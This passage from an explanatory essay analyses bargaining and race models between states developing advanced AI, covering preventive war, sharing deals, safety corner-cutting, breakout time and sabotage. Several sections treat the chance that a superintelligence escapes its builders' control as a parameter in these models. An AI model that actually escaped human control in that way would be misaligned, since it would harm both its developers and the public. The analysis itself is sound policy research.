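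The relevant interval also includes the time a state needs to turn a concession into strength. Fearon notes that each period in his model has to be long enough for a state to exploit what it gained in the last one. A shipment of chips may take months to install and use, which gives the other side time to react, but access to an existing model could be useful the same day. Monthly meetings may be too slow for that kind of concession, and the model's owner would need to be able to withdraw access between them.

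### AI systems as guarantors

All of these results assume that nobody can make the rising state keep its promises. One speculative argument, from 2026, is that AI could change this. States might put weapons under the control of an AI system built to follow agreed rules indefinitely, and that system would enforce the bargain after power had shifted. Rivals' AI systems could help create it by inspecting each other's weights or jointly training a successor. If this worked, the speed of the shift would matter much less, because the declining state could rely on promises about later periods.

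The argument could fail in several acknowledged ways. Governments might not allow their AI systems to negotiate, or might already have committed not to make deals. One side could sabotage the shared successor. Inspecting a model's weights does not by itself reveal how the model will behave, and every method of checking must itself be checked. Parties that valued each other's losses for their own sake would also have no bargain to enforce, though that seems unlikely.

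Timing may be the hardest problem. Both sides would have to build the system, test it and trust it with their weapons before either gained a decisive advantage. Rapid AI progress might provide the necessary technology sooner, but it would also leave less time to agree on its use. Such a settlement could also make the distribution of power at signing permanent, which gives a state that is still rising a reason to delay.

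### What "gradual" has to mean

Step-by-step renegotiation can keep the peace only if the odds of winning change slowly compared with how heavily the declining state discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.96 and d = 0.2, a bargain breaks if the rising state's chance of winning goes from one third to 0.72 over five years, even if the declining state sets the terms. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. By this arithmetic, a takeoff lasting several years would not be enough to rule out such a war. A fast takeoff also need not lead to war, if it changes the odds only a little or if war would be destructive enough.

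Steady progress in AI does not guarantee a steady shift in power. A state might gain almost no military advantage for a decade, then pass a capability threshold that raised its chance of winning from about 33% to 65%. For most of the decade, a rival that foresaw this and could set the terms would have no reason to attack, but it would have one when the threshold was two years away.

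## Uncertainty about who will lead, and for how long

In the calculations so far, both states knew which of them was rising and by how much. In a race to advanced AI, a government may be unsure who will gain the lead, how large the lead will be, how soon the loser could catch up, and whether its rival is already building something in secret. Some of these doubts make an agreement easier to keep.

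### When news about the race breaks a bargain

Suppose two equal states expect one of them to win an AI race next period, after which the winner would be certain to win any war. War would destroy a tenth of the pie (d = 0.1), so the winner could take 0.9 by force and the loser could keep at most 0.1. Fighting now, at even odds, is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 per period to each state. If a state waits, and puts its rival's chance of winning the race at q, it can expect at most

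0.1q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 0.9q.

If each state is equally likely to take the lead, waiting is worth 0.55 to each and attacking is worth 0.45, so neither gains by striking. If a state thinks its rival's chance of leading is above about 61 percent, waiting is worth less than 0.45, and a very patient state prefers to attack. With a discount factor of 0.96, the rival could raise that threshold to about 64 percent by handing over all of today's pie.

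These thresholds are generous, because they assume that the state gets the best possible settlement whoever wins. If the winner and loser instead split evenly what a later war would have destroyed, the threshold would be about 56 percent. If the winner fought for its share and left the loser nothing, it would be 50 percent.

In a winner-take-all race, the reason to attack comes from news that changes the odds, such as a surprisingly capable model or the loss of a chip supply, rather than from the stakes alone. In a fast race, a single result might raise a government's estimate of its rival's chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent, while in a slow race a shift that large would probably take a run of bad reports.

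Each state acts on its own estimate of its chance of leading, and the two estimates need not add up to 100 percent. If each side sees its own setbacks but only the other's successes, both may put the rival's chance at 65 percent, which gives both a motive to strike. If both overrate their own chances in the race, they are content to wait, though they are also less willing to share the prize. By contrast, the usual danger of overconfidence is that two states that overrate their chances in a war can't agree on a settlement.

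### Sharing the prize before anyone is ahead

While neither side knows who will win, both might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever country wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything.

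*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example. Each side has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would give it 10,000 units of resources and leave the other with 1. Both value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. Each would therefore accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, and an even split would give each of them 5,000. The gain from a deal is largest at even odds and almost disappears once one side is nearly sure to win. Both sides prefer an even split to the gamble as long as each has at least about an 8 percent chance of winning.

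*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the same paper by Forethought, the research group that published it, gives a second argument for making such deals early. It argues that deals made before anyone knows who will be strong tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. A state that does not yet know whether it will be strong has reason to care how the terms treat weaker states.

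Much of this depends on how governments feel about risk. A state that valued each additional unit equally would be almost indifferent between 5,000 units and an even chance of 10,000, so it would gain from the deal only by avoiding the costs of the race. Governments that fear the destruction of their state are probably more cautious, but a government that was sure of winning might not be.

The main objection to locking in post-AGI agreements is the commitment problem. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* concedes that a state confident of taking most of the resources has a strong reason to renege. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) similarly describes getting the parties to honour such agreements as a central challenge.

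In the example, though, the leader would want to renege only once its chance of winning passed about 92 percent. At 80 percent, it would value a return to the race at only about 1,600 units, far less than its 5,000 under the deal. A sharing agreement could therefore survive a large shift in the odds and still collapse when one side became almost certain to win. Signing early gives little protection to a weaker state that expects this collapse.

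Uncertainty about who will win also limits what a state can gain by cheating. In the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a state that breaks a restraint agreement improves its chance of winning, but both sides lose the safety that coordination gave them. Suppose each state would get half the benefits under the agreement, while a renewed race would give the winner everything but carry a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe that left both with nothing. Cheating would then leave a state better off only if it raised that state's chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe, above 62.5 percent, so a small head start would not be enough.

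One proposal is for both sides to grow in proportion, so that neither becomes certain to win, and for each to retaliate against small violations by the other. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* says this would work only if each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a partial precedent, since it restricted defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union stayed vulnerable to each other. The paper warns that such a balance may be too fragile, and suggests more modest deals that expire or cover only some resources.

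### Doubts about the size of the lead

A state that doesn't know how large a shift in power will be has to act on an estimate. Suppose two patient states have even odds of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing, so that their bargain breaks if one side's chance of winning will rise by more than 0.25. A state that is certain its rival's chance will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 should attack. If it thinks there is only a 50 percent chance of that rise, and otherwise no change, the expected rise is 0.2 and it should wait.

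*Peaceful Uncertainty* develops this idea in a model where states estimate future power shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems can still cause war, but models that assume states know the coming shift overpredict war. Statistical tests on power shifts and wars between states support the model. Its relevance to AI is less clear, because past capabilities may reveal little about a sudden jump caused by a new technology.

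Uncertainty about the size of a shift keeps the peace when states would otherwise be nearly certain of a large one, but it can break a bargain when they would otherwise expect a small one. If a state were sure that AI would add only 0.1 to its rival's chance of winning, it would have no reason to attack. If it came to believe that there was a 60 percent chance of a 0.1 gain and a 40 percent chance of a 0.5 gain, the expected shift would be 0.26, just enough to break the bargain.

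Patell and Guest apply the reassuring version to the United States. Its adversaries might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. Each of these doubts means they need less reassurance.

A hypothetical example shows how these doubts combine. Suppose an adversary sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The overall risk of abuse is 12.5 percent. Suppose also that the adversary now holds half of what is in dispute, would lose it all if the United States abused its advantage, and could expect 45 percent from a war at even odds. It does better by fighting if the overall risk exceeds 10 percent, as it does here. If American assurances lowered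 the chance that the United States would abuse an advantage from 50 to 30 percent, the overall risk would fall to 7.5 percent and the adversary would prefer to wait.

This reassurance weakens as evidence accumulates. Once everyone could see that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States was about to have it, the adversary would face the full 30 percent risk of abuse. It might also trust American intentions less, since Patell and Guest note that people's aims can change when overwhelming power is within reach. Even attempts at reassurance could remove useful doubts. For instance, the adversary might infer from new oversight rules for secret AI weapons that such weapons were coming.

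Uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built may also favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. In this model, moderate uncertainty about whether they can build it makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither state can be sure that racing would succeed. A smaller advantage for the winner has the same effect. The preprint also cites earlier work on AI developers who cut back on safety to get ahead, in which knowing too much about a rival's progress raises the danger.

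### Suspicion that a rival is already building

Uncertainty about what a rival is doing now is more dangerous than uncertainty about the future. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that the danger comes from military build-ups that a rival can't see and so can't deter. A state may hope to finish one in secret, leaving its rival to face a balance of power that has already changed. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

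A simplified example shows why more effective attacks make mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose the rival would lose 0.4 of the pie per period if a secret programme succeeded, and would lose 0.1 by launching a preventive attack, whether or not the programme existed. An attack with a 50 percent chance of stopping a real programme is worthwhile if the rival is at least 50 percent sure that there is one, but if the attack is certain to work, the rival need only be 25 percent sure.

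The suspected state adjusts to this. If it always built, the rival would always attack, and if it never built, the rival would never attack, so a secret programme would be safe. In the stable outcome, the state builds just often enough to leave its rival undecided. Because the rival can't tell whether the state is building, half of its attacks hit a state that is building nothing, even when attacks are unreliable. Attacks that always work discourage secret programmes, but three quarters of those that still occur are mistakes.

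The attacker's own losses have a similar effect. If AI let a state disable a suspected project with a cyberattack and lose only 0.02 by doing so, a 5 percent suspicion would be enough to justify the attack. At that level of suspicion, 19 out of 20 attacks would hit a state that had kept its word, though a government might think each one a reasonable precaution. If the victims then left the agreement, the attacker would lose much more than 0.02.

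Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which they attribute to uncertainty over a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist. The discussion under Kocher's article on their theory quotes the political scientist David Lake's objection that nearly everyone in Washington was convinced Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, the case fits the model less well, because Washington was mistakenly confident rather than uncertain. This matters for AI because inspections can resolve uncertainty but may not persuade a government that has already made up its mind.

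It is also harder to tell innocent AI work from threatening work. Kocher points out that Iran would claim its nuclear programme was peaceful even if it wanted weapons. In AI, a data centre that serves ordinary customers could also train a system with military uses, so a rival that saw the building would still have to guess its purpose. A delay in admitting inspectors might have a technical cause, and attacking over a short one would be a serious mistake, but the longer the delay lasted, the more it would look like concealment.

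Deterring a visible build-up also takes time, because the rival has to notice it, make a threat and be able to act before the investment pays off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century happening at ten times the speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. If AI capabilities grew that quickly, a government might have to act on a suspicion before it had time to check it.

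Even full transparency doesn't guarantee that a threat of attack will stop a build-up. A state will give in only if it thinks the damage from an attack would outweigh the value of the build-up. Advanced AI could bring such large economic benefits that a government might accept the risk. A government with nuclear weapons might also doubt that its rival would really attack.

### Temporary leads and lock-in

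A lead that will soon disappear harms the weaker state much less than a permanent one. If a loss begins next year and lasts n years, its present value is 1 − δⁿ times that of the same loss lasting forever, where δ is the annual discount factor. If δ is 0.96, a two-year lead causes about 8 percent of the loss that a permanent lead would, and a ten-year lead about a third. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lag meant seven months of superior power, which is far from certain, China would lose only about 2.4 percent of what it would lose from a permanent lead.

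Not knowing exactly when the lead will end makes little difference. If the weaker state has an even chance of catching up each year, so that the lead lasts two years on average, the cost is still about 8 percent.

A two-year lead amounts to a permanent shift in power if the leader can lock in a result while it is ahead, because the weaker state never recovers what it lost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how people inside a country could use AI of intermediate ability to entrench complete control, so that more capable systems would later arrive under that control. Between states, a leader might do something similar by permanently denying its rival the means to make advanced chips.

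The table compares the two dangers for a state that now has half the pie and an even chance of winning a war, with a discount factor of 0.96. Its rival takes the lead next year, and the state gets nothing while that lead lasts. If the lead ends without lock-in, the two states return to an even split.

| Share destroyed by fighting (d) | Length of lead that justifies an attack, if lock-in is impossible | Chance of lock-in that justifies an attack, if the lead lasts two years |
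|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 3 years | 3% |
| 0.20 | about 6 years | 14% |
| 0.30 | about 9 years | 25% |
| 0.50 | about 18 years | 48% |

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the weaker state should accept a rival's five-year lead, even if it gets nothing in that time, as long as it is sure to recover. But a two-year lead with a 15 percent chance of becoming permanent is enough to make it fight. These figures assume that a war would settle the contest for good. If an attack would only delay the rival, the weaker state should tolerate a longer lead and a higher chance of permanence before fighting.

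The weaker state therefore has more reason to ask what its rival could do with a lead than how long the lead will last. An agreement could help without closing the gap if it guarded against lock-in, for example by protecting the weaker side's chip supply or keeping its nuclear forces safe from attack.

### The leader's motive to act before its lead fades

A temporary lead also gives the leader a motive to break agreements, because a leader that expects its rival to catch up is a declining state even while it is ahead.

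Suppose the leader now has a 90 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the pie, and expects even odds again in two years. If it fights now, it can expect 0.72 of the pie each year, worth 18 pies at an annual discount factor of 0.96. If it waits, it might get the whole pie for two years, but after that its rival could expect 0.4 from fighting, which leaves the leader at most 0.6. Waiting is worth at most about 15.8 pies, so the leader prefers to fight.

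If the leader's advantage were going to last nine years or more, it could wait. A short lead can therefore be more dangerous than a long one, because the leader has to act before the lead disappears. This motive for war disappears if fighting is destructive enough. For example, if war would destroy 40 percent of what the two states are dividing, the leader would get more by accepting its decline. However, the leader may not need a war. Export controls, sabotage or economic pressure could preserve its advantage with much smaller losses, and the weaker state would have reason to fear all of them.

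Patell and Guest's formal model of American promises includes the fear that a leader who leaves a decisive advantage unused could lose it if a rival develops powerful AI. They assume that an aggressive government fears this more than a restrained one does. If its fear is strong enough, and breaking a promise would hurt it enough, it would rather face a preventive war immediately than promise restraint and keep that promise. An adversary can learn from the promise which kind of government it faces only in that case. If the aggressive government is less afraid of losing its lead, it will make the same promise as a restrained one.

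One of the more speculative proposals would give the weaker side time to catch up. The United States could hand valuable assets to a third party and recover them only some years after it had developed a certain level of AI, and only if it had not used its advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Its adversaries could use the interval to advance their own AI programmes or negotiate a new settlement. But the assets would have to be worth more to the United States than anything it could gain by using its advantage in this way. If it expected to lose that advantage when the interval ended, it would be most tempted to use it shortly beforehand.

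## What formal models of AI races assume and find

The bargaining models discussed so far treat AI as a source of power that two states might fight over. Most formal models of AI races leave out the fighting and focus on how much caution rivals will give up to finish first when one badly built system could ruin them all. This shared danger gives each side a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on threats from the other, but the models differ on how strong that reason is.

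### Cutting corners on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If it works, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between the teams and e = 1 means that losing is as bad as the disaster.

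Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows its own capability or the other's. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But lowering s also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(2e). With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, that rises to 80 percent.

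The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams, varying how much they know about each other. A high μ means skill matters much more than risk-taking.

| Conditions | Risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

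In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. It is usually higher when teams know both capabilities than when each knows only its own, but in the third row it is lower. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so the winner will have taken big risks only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close in capability. If enmity is low, however, a modest lead is enough for the leader to stop taking risks, and making capabilities public can then reduce the danger.

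Inspectors who check compliance with an agreement may also learn how advanced each side's AI systems are. If they report that the two sides are nearly level, they could set off the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. They would do less harm by reporting only whether each side is complying.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the choice of safety level and the enmity between rivals, but studies two states and adds luck. A state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, at a rate called decisiveness. A net lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 6, and a 99 percent chance when it is 50.

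When a small lead is worth little (low decisiveness), a state gains little by cutting corners, so both states stay careful. The risk of disaster generally rises with decisiveness. In the main numerical example, with enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public reduces the risk when decisiveness is below about 6 and increases it above that. This is because states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close, and decisiveness determines which effect is larger.

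Decisiveness measures how reliably a small lead wins the race. It is separate from enmity, which measures how much the loser loses, so a decisive race need not be winner-take-all. Of the two, speed probably affects decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments that expect rapid progress will also believe the race is decisive, which would make them more reckless. The link between those two beliefs is a conjecture, not a result derived from their model.

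The model's historical example is the US-Soviet missile race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how secrecy can drive a race, but it fits the model loosely, because the two sides were not competing for a single prize for finishing first.

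The danger grows if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions count equally, each state chooses only 55 percent as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. Each chooses less because some of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival.

### Waiting until the technology is safer

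*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a working paper marked as preliminary, lets states delay deployment while they learn more, which neither of these models allows. In every period, each of two states can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build. Their knowledge improves by chance over time. The first to succeed gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1. Since e is less than 1, both would always rather lose than cause a disaster.

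In this model, whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on the rivals' enmity and the laggard's capability. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is unlikely to win even by gambling, it gambles only if it catches up, so the risk is higher when the two are level. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles while behind and becomes more careful once level. An agreement that froze a small gap between bitter rivals could therefore leave the weaker one with a strong motive to cheat.

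Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make disaster more likely. In one example with e = 0.3, each attempt to use the most powerful version carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20 percent, the safest stable outcome is for neither state to deploy anything while one is ahead. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits. Below 17 percent, each state deploys its most powerful version. Safety research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore move both states from deploying nothing to deploying their most powerful versions. A large enough improvement still makes everyone safer. The result depends on states being able to learn by waiting, because otherwise a cautious state would gain nothing from delay.

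### When restraint needs only trust

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. An agreement therefore needs enforcement. In an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too, so it mainly needs confidence that the rival will.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is an assurance game. They start from two assumptions shared by advocates of racing: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. An AI able to overwhelm any army would also be catastrophic if its builders lost control of it. To give a state that advantage, the AI would probably have to improve too fast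 for work on controlling it to keep up. The few people in charge of it could also use it against their own country's institutions, so an American project might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect even if it won the race.

In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The printed table matches these payoffs only if the second number in each cell is the row player's. In the usual order, restraint would be best whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification would be enough.

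Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds. An agreement would make restraint worthwhile only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent. Both examples involve great danger, but they differ in how much a state loses by being the only one to hold back, compared with what it gains if both do. Katzke and Futerman choose these values rather than derive them.

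Roussel and colleagues calculate the payoffs from the underlying risks. Each of two states can race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its superintelligence will escape control. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down but remove that risk. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, each state loses C.

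Suppose the states are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence can be built. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. With W = 1 and C = 1, racing alone has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57, compared with 0.50 if both pause. The table gives one state's payoff in every case.

| What the two states do | C = 1, W = 1 | C = 3, W = 1 | C = 1, W = 0.5 |
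|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.41 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.49 |

The first column of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06), though both states would be better off if both paused than if both raced. In the other two columns, a state does better by pausing if its rival pauses, so the game is an assurance game. The game changes when C rises above about 1.6 with W = 1, or when W falls below about 0.77 with C = 1.

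A winner-take-all prize therefore doesn't rule out a stable pause, as long as governments think a catastrophe would be considerably worse than losing. Faster progress could even help if it made racing more dangerous. If the chance of losing control were 30 percent instead of 15, the change would come at C = 0.6, even though the model would also give a lone racer a bigger speed advantage.

An assurance game can still end in a race. In both of the table's assurance games, a state should pause only if it is at least 48 percent sure that its rival will too. At C = 6 and W = 1, it needs to be only 13 percent sure, and above about C = 8.9 it should pause whatever its rival does. Fear of catastrophe thus partly substitutes for verification, but only if both governments feel it. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, but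 none of these shows how much power a government would give up to avoid the risk.

Although the preprint describes racing as dominant when rivals are nearly level, its own formulas imply that a moderate lead can make a pause harder to sustain. This agrees with the finding by Stafford and colleagues about capable laggards. If one state would win 80 percent of the time when both pause, then with W = 1 a pause is stable only when C is above about 3.1, because the laggard has so little to gain from it. At C = 2, these rivals can't sustain a pause, though equal rivals can. Above 3.1, the pause needs no trust, since the leader would pause even if the laggard raced.

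The case for a moratorium assumes that pausing removes all danger and still leaves both states a chance to win. A mutual pause in this model is a slow, careful race that one of them eventually wins, so its payoffs differ from those of a ban with no end date.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about shared danger. Two players are in the last stage of a race to AGI, and each can deploy its system or wait. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and brings its owner a value V. Otherwise both players lose D. If the second player gets no share of the prize, the two positions are worth:

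- leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- following: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so each player would rather lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

If π = 0.8, V = 10, I = 1 and D = 100, leading is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and following is worth −20, so each player rushes to deploy a system that it expects to make it worse off. If D rises to 1,000, leading is worth −193 and following −200, so leading is still better by 7. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from V = 1.25 to about 26 when D is 100, and to about 251 when D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe widens the range because players then expect a loss from deployment even at larger prizes, while the advantage of leading over following stays the same.

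Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. With D = 100, following is now worth −30, so the motive to lead rises from 7 to 17. The increase is larger for a player that worries more about disaster.

Tan considers two remedies. The first would require whoever deploys first to post a deposit of 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. The second would guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example with D = 100, that share would have to be about 49 percent for the players to wait as long as would be best for them jointly.

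### Why the models disagree about shared danger

Roussel and colleagues find that shared catastrophe risk makes restraint easier to sustain, while Tan finds no such effect. The results differ mainly because Roussel and colleagues let a state consider what happens if both hold back. Tan compares leading only with following, which amounts to assuming that if one player waits, the other will deploy.

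To relax that assumption, suppose that if a player waits, its rival deploys with probability r, and otherwise neither deploys and both get 0. With D = 100, waiting is worth −20r and deploying is worth −13, so the player should wait if r is below 65 percent. With D = 1,000, it should wait if r is below about 96 percent. A bigger catastrophe therefore favours restraint, unless the rival is certain to deploy, in which case the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

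Tan argues that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But an agreement could work by lowering r, and Tan comes close to accepting this by allowing that reliable monitoring could let a leader wait if its rival was far from being able to deploy. Tan also expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race unless it leads to new rules on liability or sharing. If r is below 1, however, such a disaster could slow the race by itself, provided each government believed the disaster had frightened the other too.

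Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Players in the RAND model choose before the race begins, while players in Tan's are already racing. The same fear of catastrophe could therefore be enough to produce an early agreement but too weak to sustain it once each side thinks the other is about to deploy.

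The models also differ over whether an accident would be worse than defeat. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so when enmity is high, a team has little to lose by taking risks. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be many times worse than losing, and the moratorium in their model depends on this. Formal models can't settle which assumption is right, because that depends on how bad governments think losing control of AI would be compared with living under a rival's power.

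### One race and no renegotiation

Nearly all of these models describe a single contest that ends when someone wins or a disaster occurs. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect that states might pause at first, then race once further precautions gained them little. The model by Stafford and colleagues has many periods, but it still ends after one success. None of the models includes a later round in which the winner demands new terms, the loser catches up, or either starts a war. They therefore show when states would want restraint, but do little to show whether an agreement would survive a shift in power.

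Emery-Xu and colleagues deliberately leave out bargaining. They argue that the rewards of such a race may be so large, and the shift in power so sudden, that it makes little sense to model states as dividing the gains. But a large prize is not necessarily indivisible, and bargaining models predict that bargaining can fail precisely when power shifts suddenly. Tan's 49 percent share illustrates what is missing, because the winner would have to hand it over after gaining complete dominance, and the model does not cover whether it would.

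*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) comes closer to modelling a lasting agreement. The laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. Such a pact can hold without an outside authority to enforce it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is of certain sizes. A pact that had worked could therefore end if the lead kept growing or shrinking.

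## When the incentive to defect peaks

The incentive to break an AI agreement is strongest when one side approaches a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a state's power, or the pace of its further progress, jumps. A state that cheats far from the threshold gives its rivals plenty of time to stop it, but near the threshold a few months of secret work could decide which side wins.

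### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after breaking a restraint agreement, to reach the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. The agreement protects the other side only if breakout time is longer than the time that side needs to notice the breach and stop it.

Suppose a rival takes three months to detect cheating and another six to respond effectively. A state that starts cheating twelve months from the threshold is stopped three months before reaching it. A state that starts six months away reaches the threshold three months before the response takes effect.

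If the breakout time is between six and nine months, the rival can stop the programme only by responding before it has detected anything. This gives the rival the motive that Debs and Monteiro describe for attacking on suspicion. If the breakout time is under six months, even an immediate response comes too late.

In practice, detection depends partly on luck, so the temptation to cheat grows gradually. Suppose the rival has a one in three chance of noticing in any month. A state that cheats twelve months from the threshold succeeds only if it stays hidden for the first six, and its chance of doing so is about 9 percent. At nine months, its chance of success is about 30 percent, and at six months it is certain to succeed. If the gain from success equals the loss from getting caught, the state should cheat once its breakout time falls below about eight months. If the gain is four times the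 loss, that cutoff rises to about ten months.

The state that fears losing has reasons to wait, because its rival's project might fail and an attack might start a war. If an attack would delay the rival by only a few months, the state also gains little by launching it early. But if a response takes six months, the state has to begin at least six months before the rival crosses the threshold, and after that it may have no useful option. The motives to cheat and to attack can therefore both peak within the same few months.

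### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Breakout time can shrink even if both sides obey the agreement. A cap on computing power limits the machines a state may use, but better algorithms let the same machines do more. If the computing power needed for a given result falls to a third of its previous level every year, a state needs only a ninth as much after two years.

Suppose two states sign an agreement under which the permitted computers would need 54 months to train a system that crosses the threshold. If training becomes three times faster each year, they would need 18 months after one year and six months after two. If detection and response still take nine months in total, the agreement stops protecting either side after about 20 months, even though nobody has broken it. The table shows how much this depends on the assumed rate of improvement.

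| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Computing power needed after two years | Time until breakout falls from 54 to 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 44% of the original | about 53 months |
| 2 times | 25% | about 31 months |
| 3 times | 11% | about 20 months |
| 10 times | 1% | about 9 months |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the states would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep the breakout time at 54 months. They could instead restrict algorithm research, but inspectors would find that harder to check than the number of chips. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers spent considerably less than American companies did on leading models, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Senior American officials said the model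 had surprised them.

### Sabotage before the finish

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will not wait for a rival to cross the threshold. The result is a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for dominance must expect its rivals to disable its project before it is nearly complete. The project would endanger rivals whether or not it succeeded, because its owner could use a superintelligence against them or lose control of it.

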